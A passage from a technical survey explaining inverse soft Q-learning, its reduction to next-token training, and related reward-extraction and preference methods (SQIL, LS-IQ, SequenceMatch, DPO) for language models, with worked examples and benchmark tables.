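If the utility function may depend on the agent's own actions, log-probabilities are allowed again as utilities, and the score just measures how far the policy is from uniform. The loaded die then scores 0.29, more than the mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward its own text would not be very insightful. They propose using variables that exclude the actions, such as the states. That fails in the token MDP, where every state contains all the tokens written so far. A meaningful test would need variables that are coarser or further removed from the tokens, such as whether a program passes its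 tests or what a reader does next. It would also require running different policies in the relevant environment, and MacDermott and colleagues warn that the computation may be intractable in large problems.

### A restricted reward for toxicity

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tried to recover a reward from language models whose training reward they already knew. They tuned two small Pythia models (70 million and 410 million parameters) by reinforcement learning to produce less toxic text, with a toxicity classifier supplying the reward.

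They restricted the recovered reward to a linear function of the base model's internal representation of a text. They treated non-toxic outputs from the tuned model as expert behavior and toxic outputs from the earlier model as inferior, then looked for a function that scored the expert outputs higher by a clear margin. This max-margin method doesn't assume soft optimality. Unlike a table of log-probabilities, a linear function can fail to separate the two groups.

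On 500 labeled test sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered reward classified 84.15% correctly for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger one, although the abstract gives the figure as "up to 85%". The reward recovered from a poorly tuned version of the smaller model was about 50% accurate, no better than chance. The researchers also used the recovered rewards to tune new models. The new 70-million-parameter model had a 6.15% probability of toxic output on a standard set of prompts, compared with 6.71% for the originally tuned model and 12.38% before tuning.

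The failure on the poorly tuned model suggests that the method depends on how tuning changed the outputs. But the researchers sorted those outputs into toxic and non-toxic before fitting, which already provided much of the information the method was supposed to recover. Accuracy on labeled sentences also measures agreement with the labels, not with the reward used in training. A faithful copy of the original classifier would have reproduced its mistakes, but the recovered rewards slightly outperformed it.

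Even with this restriction, the reward was not unique. Over 60 rounds of fitting on the smaller model, Joselowitz and colleagues found eight rewards that classified text about equally well but gave quite different scores. Some mainly penalized toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. The researchers regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose among the candidates. However, someone trying to discover what a model was trained to do cannot identify the reward from good accuracy alone.

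### A trivial correspondence can still be useful

One reply is that the correspondence was meant to help train models, not to reveal something about any particular model. Rafailov and colleagues state that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, then immediately ask how to tune the model so that the reward is one people want. It helps that every full-support policy corresponds to some reward. A developer can train the policy directly, without a separate reward or value network, and know that the restriction to softmax policies rules out no finite reward.

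*Direct Value Optimization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses the correspondence this way to train models on mathematical reasoning. The method treats each step of a solution as an action and estimates the value of partial solutions by exploring many continuations and checking the final answers. It then adjusts the model so that β log(π/π_ref) for each step matches the step's reward plus the change in estimated value. After three rounds, the accuracy of the open model Llama3-8B-Instruct rose from 74.6% to 80.6% on a set of grade-school problems and from 22.5% to 26.5% on a harder set. Because the value estimates came from checking answers, this training connected the model's logits to correctness, which the theorem alone could not do.

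## Inverse soft Q-learning and its relation to maximum likelihood

So far we have mostly assumed that we know a policy's exact probabilities. In imitation learning we have only demonstrations, a finite record of what an expert did in the states it visited. Garg and colleagues designed IQ-Learn (inverse soft Q-learning) to learn from such records. It trains a network to output Q-values, which yield both a policy and a reward. When the demonstrations are texts and are the only training data, its objective reduces to next-token training plus a penalty on the size of the rewards.

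### The max-min problem

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, treat imitation as a contest between a reward function r and a learner's policy π. Leaving out discounting, the problem is to maximize over r, and minimize over π,

E_expert[Σ r(s,a)] − E_π[Σ r(s,a)] − α H(π) − ψ(r)

The sums cover a whole run, H(π) is the learner's total expected entropy, and ψ is a regularizer, here a penalty on the reward function. For any given reward, the minimizing π is the policy with the highest reward plus entropy. The maximization over r then selects the reward that puts the expert as far ahead of that policy as possible.

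Ho and Ermon's method, GAIL, trains a policy network against a second network that learns to tell the expert's behavior from the policy's and supplies the reward. Arenz and Neumann, in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, warn that such training can be unstable and that proofs of convergence cover only small policy updates. IQ-Learn avoids adversarial training by rewriting the problem so that only a Q-function has to be learned.

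### Replacing rewards with Q-functions

For a fixed policy π, the soft value of following it from state s is

V^π(s) = Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − α log π(a|s)]

and the inverse soft Bellman operator becomes r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V^π(s'). Garg and colleagues prove that this operator is a bijection, a one-to-one match between Q-functions and rewards. To get from a reward back to its Q-function, write Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^π(s') and keep substituting the same formula for the Q-values inside V^π. Their proof uses a discount factor below 1 to make the substitutions converge. For texts of limited length, the substitutions stop when the text does.

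The lemma pairs rewards with Q-functions rather than with policies, so it doesn't remove the ambiguity in inferring a reward from behavior. The Q-function it gives is also that of the fixed policy, which need not be optimal. In the two-step example, a writer who tosses a fair coin for each token has a soft Q-value of 1.693 for opening with b, below the optimal 2.127, because half of those openings lead to the worthless bb.

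The bijection lets us search over Q-functions instead of rewards. The learner's expected reward plus entropy is just V^π in the starting state, so the problem becomes

E_expert[Σ (Q(s_t,a_t) − V^π(s_{t+1}))] − E[V^π(s_0)] − ψ(r)

Without the penalty, V^π appears only with a minus sign, so minimizing over π means making V^π as large as possible in every state. The softmax of Q does this, and V^π then equals the soft value V, the log-sum-exp from the soft Bellman equations. Garg and colleagues prove that the softmax remains the solution with the penalties in their theory. This leaves a single objective to maximize:

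J(Q) = E_expert[Σ (Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1}))] − E[V(s_0)] − ψ(r)

J is concave in the Q-values, so every local maximum is a global maximum when the Q-values are optimized directly in a table. This isn't guaranteed when optimizing the weights of a neural network.

An inverse Bellman operator had already linked imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning. Garg and colleagues credit earlier work, including *Bridging the Gap Between Imitation Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Piot, Geist and Pietquin, 2017), with noting a formal equivalence between them. In 2014, Piot, Geist and Pietquin had trained a classifier on an expert's actions while penalizing the size of the rewards that its scores implied.

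### The penalty on rewards

Garg and colleagues consider penalties that bound the rewards, force them to vary smoothly, or grow with their squares. Each choice makes the learner minimize a different statistical distance between its own visits to state-action pairs and the expert's, while keeping its entropy high. The squared penalty corresponds to the χ² divergence and takes the form c × E_expert[Σ r²], where c sets its strength. For a given learner, the maximizing reward is then

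r(s,a) = (1 − ρ(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a)) / 2c

where ρ and ρ_E are the frequencies with which the learner and the expert take action a in state s.

The learner ends up slightly more random than the expert, and the recovered reward measures the remaining difference between them. If the learner copied the expert perfectly, this reward would be zero everywhere, and the best policy would then be the one with the most entropy, which is generally not the expert's. Garg and colleagues also note that the learned policy stays close to the expert's but may not equal it.

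### Offline and online training

Offline IQ-Learn uses only the demonstrations. In the online form, the learner also acts in the environment, and half of each training batch comes from its own runs. Both forms replace V(s_0) with an average of V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) over observed steps, because using V(s_0) directly led the network to overfit the starting states. These differences add up to V(s_0) over a complete run.

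If the set of actions is finite, one Q-network is enough. With continuous actions, such as the forces on a robot's joints, computing the log-sum-exp exactly is impractical, so a second network approximates the softmax policy. After training, Q(s,a) − V(s') gives the reward for any observed step.

### How the objective collapses to log-likelihood

Now take a single demonstrated text of T tokens, with no discount and no penalty. Because the transitions are deterministic, its contribution to J is

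Σ [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_0)

= Σ Q(s_t,a_t) − [V(s_0) + V(s_1) + … + V(s_T)]

= Σ [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_t)] − V(s_T)

= α Σ log π(a_t|s_t)

where t runs from 0 to T − 1. The last step uses V(s_T) = 0 at the end of the text and the softmax identity α log π = Q − V. Maximizing the objective is therefore maximum likelihood estimation, or behavioral cloning. The claim that pretrained language models already contain a reward model relies on this identity.

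For the text ba in the two-step example, the sum of Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1}) is 2, and subtracting V(s_0) = 2.6265 gives −0.6265, the log-probability of ba. Maximizing this objective, like next-token training, does not determine each state's free constant.

Deterministic transitions and the lack of a discount simplify the derivation but aren't essential. Garg and colleagues prove that the same cancellation holds on average for any transitions and any discount factor. Discounting only gives later actions less weight in the log-likelihood. The zero terminal value does matter, because the term −V(s_T) remains if a demonstration stops partway through a text. Training could then raise the objective without limit by lowering all the logits in that last state.

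In *Inverse Factorized Q-Learning for Cooperative Multi-agent Imitation Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2024) write out the IQ-Learn objective without a penalty and list behavioral cloning as a separate method that ignores the environment's dynamics. For a single controller that sees the whole state, the cancellation makes the two objectives equal, apart from the discount weights. Their method for teams of agents passes values and rewards through two more networks, so the terms need not cancel.

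### What the penalty adds

With the squared penalty and α = 1, the offline objective is

Σ log π(a_t|s_t) − c Σ [Q(s_t,a_t) − V(s_{t+1})]²

Garg and colleagues give a discounted version of this formula and note its similarity to regularized behavioral cloning. The penalty couples the Q-values of neighboring steps, because raising the logits in one state changes the penalized reward of the step that leads to it.

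In the two-step example, suppose we have unlimited demonstrations and a penalty so weak that it barely changes the policy. The penalty then selects, from all the rewards that fit the policy, the one with the smallest expected sum of squares:

| Text | Original rewards for the two tokens | Rewards with the smallest squares |
|---|---|---|
| aa | 0 and 1 | −0.231 and −0.231 |
| ab | 0 and 1 | −0.231 and −0.231 |
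| ba | 0 and 2 | 0.150 and 0.388 |
| bb | 0 and 0 | 0.150 and −1.612 |

The penalty fixes all three free constants, but not at their original values. The rewards it selects have an expected sum of squares of 0.32, compared with 2.53 for the original rewards. Each text's total reward falls by 1.462, the policy's expected reward, so the differences between texts stay the same. The penalty, not the expert's behavior, determines how each total is divided among the text's tokens.

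A stronger penalty also changes the policy, which can help when demonstrations are scarce. Garg and colleagues trained offline on a single demonstration of CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Training was stable and converged with a discount factor of 0.99. When the discount factor was zero, the penalty applied to each Q-value separately and no longer linked one step to the next, and training became unstable and the agent's score declined.

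### What online data adds

Adding the learner's own runs to the objective isn't enough to prevent the collapse, because V(s_t) − V(s_{t+1}) still sums to V(s_0) along any complete run, whichever policy produced the run. Online data changes the exact solution when the penalty also covers the new states. An action the expert never took then gets a Q-value close to the soft value of the state it leads to, so the learner can learn which actions lead back to states the expert visited.

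*SQIL* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2019) had already based a method on this effect. SQIL runs soft Q-learning without learning a reward function. Every demonstrated step gets a reward of 1, every step the learner takes itself gets 0, and half of each batch comes from each source. The training loss is the squared difference between Q(s,a) and the sum of the constant reward and the next state's soft value.

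Their explanation uses the telescoping sum in the opposite direction. They start from behavioral cloning with a squared penalty on the implied rewards, a variant of the 2014 method from Piot and his coauthors. With no discount and a zero terminal value, the negative log-likelihood equals V(s_0) minus the sum of the implied rewards. Completing the square then gives

−r + c r² = c (r − 1/2c)² − 1/4c

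so the penalized loss pulls every demonstrated reward toward the constant 1/2c and also holds down V(s_0). SQIL keeps the constant target and drops the V(s_0) term.

They tested the parts of the method on Lunar Lander, a simulated landing game, from the usual starting position and from one that never occurs in the demonstrations. The table gives the best success rate over 100 consecutive training episodes.

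| Method | New start | Usual start |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral cloning | 0.07 | 0.93 |
| Behavioral cloning with the penalty and online data | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| SQIL | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| SQIL without the learner's own runs | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| SQIL with a discount factor of zero | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| SQIL with runs from a random policy | 0.47 | 0.82 |

From the usual start, plain behavioral cloning did as well as any other method. It did worse from the new start, and SQIL avoided this problem only when it used both the learner's own runs and the link between steps. Reddy and colleagues had expected SQIL and the penalized version of cloning to perform similarly. The gap between them suggests that the V(s_0) term hurts performance.

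Garg and colleagues isolate the same weakness in a three-state task lasting 100 steps. The single demonstration never enters one of the states, but a learner that copies it lands there half the time. Behavioral cloning had no data for that state and scored 54 out of 100. SQIL and online IQ-Learn both scored 100 because they learned from their own runs which action leads back.

Reddy and colleagues also argue that behavioral cloning doesn't generally produce a valid soft Q-function, one that satisfies the soft Bellman equation for some reward. That conflicts with a second bijection that Garg and colleagues proved, which uses the log-sum-exp value and gives every Q-function a reward for which it is optimal. The sounder part of Reddy and colleagues' argument is that cloning leaves both the Q-values and the implied rewards arbitrary in states outside the demonstrations.

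As a SQIL learner improves, its runs increasingly resemble the demonstrations but still earn zero reward, so the same action in the same state can appear in the data with a reward of one and a reward of zero. Reddy and colleagues balance each batch between demonstrations and the learner's runs, and stop training once the loss levels off. Garg and colleagues argue that SQIL has no unique point of convergence and can become unstable near the end of training.

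### LS-IQ and the learner's own data

In their continuous-control experiments, Garg and colleagues applied the squared penalty to the learner's data as well as the expert's, although their theory covers only the expert's. *LS-IQ* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2023) shows that if the penalty weights both equally, completing the square turns the objective into a regression problem with an entropy term. The target reward is 1/c for the expert's steps and −1/c for the learner's. With c = 1, these targets are 1 and −1, close to SQIL's 1 and 0.

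The change also stabilizes the rewards. When the penalty applies only to expert data, the reward for an action the learner takes but the expert never does falls toward minus infinity. When it applies to both expert and learner data, the optimal reward lies between −1/c and 1/c, and it is still zero wherever the learner and expert behave alike.

Al-Hafez and colleagues identify three flaws in this version of IQ-Learn. One is that a penalty on the learner's data depends on the learner's policy, so the softmax of Q no longer solves the inner problem exactly. They added a network to correct for this, but it made little difference in their tests.

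The second flaw is that IQ-Learn gives the final state a value of zero. A learner that has strayed from the demonstrations has an expected reward of about −1/c for each further step, so it can improve its return by ending the episode, for example by falling over. LS-IQ instead gives the final state the value of receiving the target reward forever, which is the target divided by 1 − γ. On a small navigation task with a forbidden zone that ends the episode, this change let the agent reach its goal reliably. The formula has no finite value when γ = 1, so it does not apply directly to text modeled without discounting.

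The last flaw is a version of the free-constant problem. If a demonstration never reaches an end state, nothing in it determines the overall level of the Q-values, so they can drift during training. LS-IQ trains every demonstrated Q-value toward the fixed number (1/c)/(1 − γ). Al-Hafez and colleagues concede that this is not strictly equivalent to the original problem and that they can justify it only intuitively. The change still improved performance significantly, more than the additional networks did.

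Al-Hafez and colleagues tested LS-IQ on five standard simulated robots and a model of the Atlas humanoid. In the main comparison, with 1 to 25 demonstrations, it matched or beat GAIL, SQIL and IQ-Learn. One variant of IQ-Learn did poorly on Atlas, Walker and Hopper, where episodes are more likely to end early. They suspect that the variant's treatment of end states caused this.

### Benchmark scores

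Garg and colleagues tested IQ-Learn offline on CartPole, Lunar Lander and Acrobot (a two-link pendulum that the agent must swing upward), using 1 to 15 demonstrations and keeping only every fifth or twentieth step of each. IQ-Learn strongly outperformed the earlier methods, including behavioral cloning and ValueDICE, an adversarial method that also learns Q-functions. With one demonstration, it matched the expert on Acrobot and came close on CartPole.

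For online learning, they used simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics engine. These are the average scores with ten demonstrations:

| Robot | Behavioral cloning | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1345 | 3322 | 3399 | 3529 | 3533 |
| Half-Cheetah | 2701 | 4280 | 4840 | 5154 | 5098 |
| Walker | 3730 | 4417 | 4384 | 5212 | 5274 |
| Ant | 2272 | 3997 | 4507 | 4683 | 4700 |
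| Humanoid | 2057 | 372 | 2001 | 5288 | 5313 |

With only one demonstration, IQ-Learn scored 5227 on Humanoid, compared with 645 for ValueDICE and 233 for GAIL. The Atari tests covered six games, with 20 demonstrations each. IQ-Learn scored 19 on Pong, compared with the expert's 21, and 320 on Breakout, compared with the expert's 376. It fell well short of the expert on BeamRider, scoring 3025 to the expert's 4295, but beat the expert on Qbert.

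IQ-Learn could interact with the environment during training and behavioral cloning could not, so the gap between them in the table doesn't measure the value of the objective alone. The offline results are better evidence for the penalty because both methods had the same data in that setting.

IQ-Learn can still become unbalanced during training. Continuous actions require a separate policy network, which brings back some of the difficulty of training two networks together. Li, Huang and Su (2025), in *Reward-free World Models for Online Imitation Learning*, combined IQ-Learn's objective with a learned model of the environment. On some tasks, the Q-network became so good at separating expert data from the learner's that the policy network failed to learn, so they added a second penalty.

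### Do the recovered rewards match the true ones?

Garg and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with the environments' actual rewards. The correlation was 0.99 for CartPole and Hopper, 0.92 for Lunar Lander, 0.86 for Half-Cheetah and 0.67 for Pong. On Hopper, the correlation was 0.90 for GAIL's rewards and 0.72 for SQIL's.

The Hopper figures compare the total rewards of whole episodes. The CartPole figures must too, because CartPole gives the same reward at every step and only the totals vary. But summing rewards over an episode cancels most of the effect of shaping, so a high correlation between totals is weak evidence that the method assigned reward to the right steps. In the two-step example, the rewards with the smallest squares have totals that correlate perfectly with the original totals, yet they are wrong for nearly every token.

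On a small grid world, IQ-Learn recovered individual reward values very similar to those from the maximum-entropy method of Ziebart and colleagues, and it ran more than three times as fast. Because the two methods share the same assumptions about the expert, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement with a known reward would be.

Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the recovered rewards depend on the environment's dynamics, so one cannot simply reuse them in a different environment. They also tried a variant whose rewards depend only on the state. In a maze, it gave high rewards on all sides of the goal, regardless of the direction the agent came from.

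## Inverse soft Q-learning applied to language models

Developers usually use supervised fine-tuning, which is next-token training on example responses, to teach a pretrained language model to respond to prompts. Without a penalty on the implied rewards, IQ-Learn reduces to the same objective. To improve on fine-tuning, it needs that penalty or another addition, such as text the model wrote itself or a further round of reinforcement learning.

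### Compounding errors in text

The usual argument for these additions is that mistakes accumulate. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) restates a result that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proved in 2011. If a cloned policy errs with probability ε in the states an expert visits, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow as T²ε. Suppose a model picks a wrong token 1% of the time, and every token after its first mistake is also wrong. On average, a 10-token text then contains 0.53 mistakes and a 100-token text contains 37. If the model recovered after each mistake, the 100-token text would contain one on average.

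*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites the same quadratic growth to argue for learning a reward from demonstrations. But that growth is a worst case. One odd word rarely ruins the rest of a paragraph, and most texts have several acceptable next tokens.

Ross and his coauthors showed that the error grows only linearly if the learner trains on the states it reaches itself and an expert supplies the right action in each. A language model can easily generate such states by appending tokens, but no expert is available, since nobody has written down how a good author would continue the model's flawed paragraphs.

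### SequenceMatch and the backspace

In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) adapted IQ-Learn to address this problem. They point out that next-token training weights each state by how often it occurs in the data, so it barely constrains the model's behavior in states outside the data. A model that matched the data perfectly would never reach those states, but real models match it only approximately.

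The method adds a penalty to the objective on squared implied rewards, computed on both the training text and text sampled from the model. This penalty corresponds to the χ² divergence between the data and an equal mixture of data and model output, as in LS-IQ.

It also adds a backspace action that deletes the last token. Without one, even a model that recognizes its mistake must continue from it.

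Ordinary text contains no backspaces, so Cundy and Ermon inserted random tokens into the training data, each followed by a backspace. They then fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on web text. They measured the results with MAUVE, which scores how closely generated text resembles human text overall, and perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

| Training | MAUVE | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
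| Next-token | 0.85 ± 0.03 | 6.99 |
| Next-token with backspace | 0.84 ± 0.02 | 7.02 |
| Unlikelihood | 0.89 ± 0.02 | 7.10 |
| SequenceMatch | 0.91 ± 0.02 | 7.13 |

The backspace alone didn't help, so the gain depends on the new objective. But the objective adds both a penalty and text generated by the model, and this comparison can't separate their effects. Unlikelihood training, which penalizes repetition, scored within the margin of error of SequenceMatch. Cundy and Ermon object that penalizing repetition is a rule of thumb that would make no sense for arithmetic, where repeated digits are often correct.

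The SequenceMatch experiments also included training on 5,000 questions about adding and subtracting in different number bases. SequenceMatch beat both next-token training and behavioral cloning with backspaces, though only slightly when the training data contained no inserted errors. Given partial answers with random wrong digits, the SequenceMatch model deleted those digits in all four published examples, but it didn't always reach the right answer afterward.

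Evidence about the penalty comes from one experiment, in which replacing the χ² divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, with other settings unchanged, reduced accuracy from 85–90% to 60%. Part of that drop may come from unstable training, because the Jensen–Shannon version is undefined for strongly negative rewards and needed a patch.

On web text, a training step took 5.4 times as long as in next-token training, partly because the model had to generate samples.

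### Maximum likelihood with a temporal-difference penalty

Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the ordinary token MDP and asked how much IQ-Learn could achieve without sampling. They minimize the average, over the demonstrated tokens, of

−log π(a|s) + λ [log π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s')]²

where V is the soft value divided by the temperature. The first term is the next-token loss. The expression in brackets is the implied reward, since log π(a|s) + V(s) is the Q-value in the same units. This is the squared penalty from Garg and colleagues with c = λ. Wulfmeier and colleagues call it temporal-difference regularization because it compares values at successive steps. Developers can add the penalty gradually by raising λ from zero.

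A pretrained model's logits start with an arbitrary constant in each state, and the penalty must change these constants before the implied rewards mean much. Wulfmeier and colleagues began with a short period of pure next-token training and found they needed no other correction.

"Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning" compared IQ-Learn with ordinary next-token training. It fine-tuned T5 models with 250 million to 3 billion parameters on news summaries (XSUM) and grade-school math problems (GSM8k), and a small PaLM 2 model on GSM8k, summaries of Reddit posts (TLDR) and 285 million English–German translation examples (WMT22). IQ-Learn usually improved task scores slightly and made the outputs noticeably more varied. On small subsets of XSUM, next-token training overfitted and its scores fell as training continued, while IQ-Learn's did not.

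The translation results show the effect of the penalty separately from the effect of the model's own text. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. Each row of the table gives the test score for the value of λ that did best on separate validation data.

| Weight on the model's own text | BLEU without penalty | BLEU with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32.34 | 34.63 |
| 0.1 | 32.77 | 34.50 |
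| 0.2 | 32.31 | 34.54 |

The penalty added about two points, and the model's own text added nothing further. Without the penalty, that text shouldn't affect training, so the spread in the middle column gives a rough idea of the noise.

On GSM8k, adding the model's own text to IQ-Learn barely changed accuracy but made the answers considerably more varied. It also slowed training. For the largest T5 model, an IQ-Learn update took 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.03 for next-token training, and generating the samples took another 1.82 seconds.

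To test whether the penalty helped simply by making the model more random, Wulfmeier and colleagues added an entropy bonus to next-token training. This reduced accuracy more than IQ-Learn did for the same variety, and stronger bonuses sharply reduced performance. They suggest that IQ-Learn does better because it accounts for entropy over whole texts rather than token by token.

They attribute the small benefit of sampling to the model's inability to undo a token. In a toy problem, an agent had to cross a row of states while 10% of its moves went wrong. Training on its own runs raised its success rate by over 11% when it could return from a wrong move, but the difference was within the margin of error when it couldn't. This supports Cundy and Ermon's decision to pair sampling with a backspace.

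### What the extracted rewards measure

Wulfmeier and colleagues also summed the implied rewards over each text sampled from their models and compared the totals with the usual score for each task. When IQ-Learn training included some of the model's own text, the rank correlation was 0.64 for Reddit summaries (using ROUGE-1, a measure of word overlap), 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for math accuracy. For next-token training, it was between −0.05 and 0.04. The correlation on translation rose with λ, and only training with the model's own text gave consistent correlations across tasks.

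The free constants may explain part of this contrast. Without discounting, a text's total implied reward is its log-probability plus the soft value of its prompt. Next-token training leaves that soft value arbitrary. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) notes the same for IQ-Learn without the penalty.

The penalty constrains the soft value of each prompt. Because the correlations combine texts from different prompts, they may partly reflect which prompts are easy rather than which responses are good. Comparing several responses to the same prompt would remove this ambiguity. ROUGE and BLEU also measure overlap with reference texts, so a high correlation is not evidence that readers would prefer the high-reward responses.

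### The case for a separate reward model

Fine-tuning already produces a policy, so a developer may wonder why it's worth extracting a reward as well. Sun and van der Schaar give three reasons for having an explicit reward model:

- People find it easier to compare responses than to write good ones, and a reward model can learn from comparisons.
- A model that maximizes a reward can discover ways of reasoning that its demonstrations don't contain.
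- A reward model can score candidate responses while the system is in use, so that the system returns only the best.

The first reason favors preference data over demonstrations. To support the second, Sun and van der Schaar cite DeepSeek-R1, a model that learned long chains of reasoning from automatic checks of its answers. This is evidence for training against a reliable reward, but it doesn't show that rewards inferred from demonstrations are reliable.

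To learn from demonstrations, they train a classifier D to distinguish the demonstrated responses from the model's own, and use log D − log(1 − D) as the reward. With an optimal classifier, this equals the log of the ratio of the demonstrators' probability for a response to the model's. A response that demonstrators write twice as often as the model does has a reward of log 2, or about 0.69. As with IQ-Learn's squared penalty, the reward is zero once the model matches the demonstrators.

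### A dense reward from a fine-tuned model

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, extract a reward for every token from a fine-tuned model, without training a classifier. They start from the equivalence between fine-tuning and IQ-Learn without a penalty, and write the fine-tuned model's log-probabilities, at temperature 1, as

log π_SFT(a|s) = r(s,a) + V(s') − V(s)

where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. They call r the task reward, and the other two terms are potential-based shaping. Training on log π_SFT therefore gives the same average policy update as training on r, and there is no need to estimate V.

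This decomposition works for any full-support policy, so it can't show that r is what the demonstrators cared about.

Nor does it explain how further training could improve the model, because π_SFT is already soft-optimal for log π_SFT at temperature 1. To get a different policy, the objective has to change. Li and colleagues use almost no regularization, with a KL weight of 0.00001. But log-probabilities are never positive, so maximizing their sum without an entropy term favors short responses. They correct for this by subtracting the log-probability under a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning:

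r̂(s,a) = log π_SFT(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

This is a log-ratio reward with β = 1 and the halfway checkpoint as the reference model. It is no longer just a shaped version of r. If both models implied the same task reward, they would be the same policy and r̂ would be zero everywhere. The reward comes only from what changed in the second half of fine-tuning, and maximizing it pushes the model further in the direction of that change.

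Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and the probability of one rises from 0.5 at the checkpoint to 0.6 at the end of fine-tuning. Maximizing r̂ with a KL penalty of 1 toward the final model raises that probability to 0.69, and a penalty of 0.1 raises it to 0.99. This helps if the second half of fine-tuning improved the model, but it also amplifies any undesirable behavior the model learned.

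Li and colleagues illustrate the reward with a calculation of overtime pay. When they changed a correct multiplier of 1.2 to 2.2, the wrong digit got a low reward, while the rewards for most other tokens changed little. This is encouraging, but it is only one example.

### Two bounds on the reward's error

They also offer a theorem to show that a good policy implies a good reward:

‖r̂(π) − r*‖ ≤ (1/μ) ‖ρ_π − ρ_E‖

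Here r̂(π) is the reward that best separates the expert from policy π, and r* is the reward at the solution of the inverse reinforcement learning problem. ρ_π and ρ_E give how often the policy and the expert visit each state-action pair. The number μ measures the curvature of the reward penalty. The two sides use different but matching measures of distance.

The theorem requires μ to be positive, but the equivalence with fine-tuning assumes no penalty, which makes μ zero and the bound infinite. The r̂(π) in the theorem also differs from the log-ratio reward used in training. So the theorem doesn't establish that the extracted reward is accurate.

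Another bound guarantees that a gain of m in the extracted reward raises the true reward by at least m − 2Hε, where H is the maximum length and ε is the largest error on any token. At the experiments' limit of 1,024 tokens, an ε of 0.01 could cancel a gain of 20, so the case for the method rests on its experimental results.

### Results of further reinforcement learning

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four pretrained models on 100,000 prompts with demonstrations, then trained them further on the models' own responses to the same prompts. Their method, Dense-Path REINFORCE, raises or lowers the probability of each token according to the total r̂ from that token onward. They compared it with SPIN and GSIL, two methods that also use demonstrations and the model's own responses, and with a version of Dense-Path REINFORCE that gives the whole reward at the end of the response. The table shows how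 often GPT-4o preferred each method's responses to the fine-tuned model's on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts. A score of 50% means no improvement.

| Model | SPIN | GSIL | Reward at the end | Dense reward | Dense reward without checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 53.3 | 56.7 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 46.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 51.4 | 53.3 | 54.6 | 55.2 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 55.0 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 60.7 | 40.3 |
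| Gemma-3-4B | 54.7 | 57.1 | 58.0 | 58.9 | 48.1 |

The dense reward also did best on two other sets of prompts. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations from 1 to 10, it scored 0.22 to 0.46 points higher than fine-tuning, although GSIL scored slightly higher still for Gemma.

This gain comes from further reinforcement learning on the model's own responses, not from a regularizer, since the original fine-tuning had no penalty on rewards. Sampling from the model doesn't by itself explain the lead over SPIN and GSIL, which also train on the model's own text.

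In theory, spreading the reward over tokens shouldn't change the average update, because rewards earned before a token don't depend on the choice of that token. Leaving them out only reduces noise. Putting the V terms back into the reward shouldn't change the average update either, but it lowered the Arena-Hard scores by 2.3 to 8.9 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to noisy values of V, which fine-tuning didn't require to be accurate.

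The checkpoint made a larger difference. Without it, the reward was just the fine-tuned model's log-probability, and all four models did worse on Arena-Hard after further training than after fine-tuning alone.

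## Preference-trained language models as Q-functions

Li and colleagues took their log-ratio from two checkpoints of one fine-tuning run, so it contained no information about which responses people prefer. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a log-ratio of the same form on people's choices between responses. These choices give the DPO log-ratio some information about people's preferences, which the algebra behind the Q-function interpretation can't supply.

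### From choices to a log-ratio

The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label showing which one a person preferred. DPO assumes that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If w is the preferred response and l is the other, then

P(w preferred to l) = σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

A reward difference of 1 means that people choose the better response 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%.

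Classical reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a separate reward model to these choices, then tunes the language model against it with a KL penalty. DPO combines the two stages. Under the penalty, the optimal model gives each response y to a prompt x its reference probability times exp(r/β), divided by a constant Z(x) that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

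r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term is the log-ratio reward. The second is the soft value of the prompt, which is the same for both responses and disappears when we subtract one reward from the other. DPO therefore minimizes, on average over the labeled pairs,

−log σ(β log(π(w|x)/π_ref(w|x)) − β log(π(l|x)/π_ref(l|x)))

This is an ordinary classification loss, and the only thing it trains is the language model itself.

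In the two-step example with a reference model that opens with a 90% of the time, and with β = 1, the optimal model has these log-ratios:

| Text | Reward | Reference probability | Tuned probability | Log-ratios of the two tokens | Total log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0.45 | 0.427 | −0.053 and 0 | −0.053 |
| ab | 1 | 0.45 | 0.427 | −0.053 and 0 | −0.053 |
| ba | 2 | 0.05 | 0.129 | 0.381 and 0.566 | 0.947 |
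| bb | 0 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.381 and −1.434 | −1.053 |

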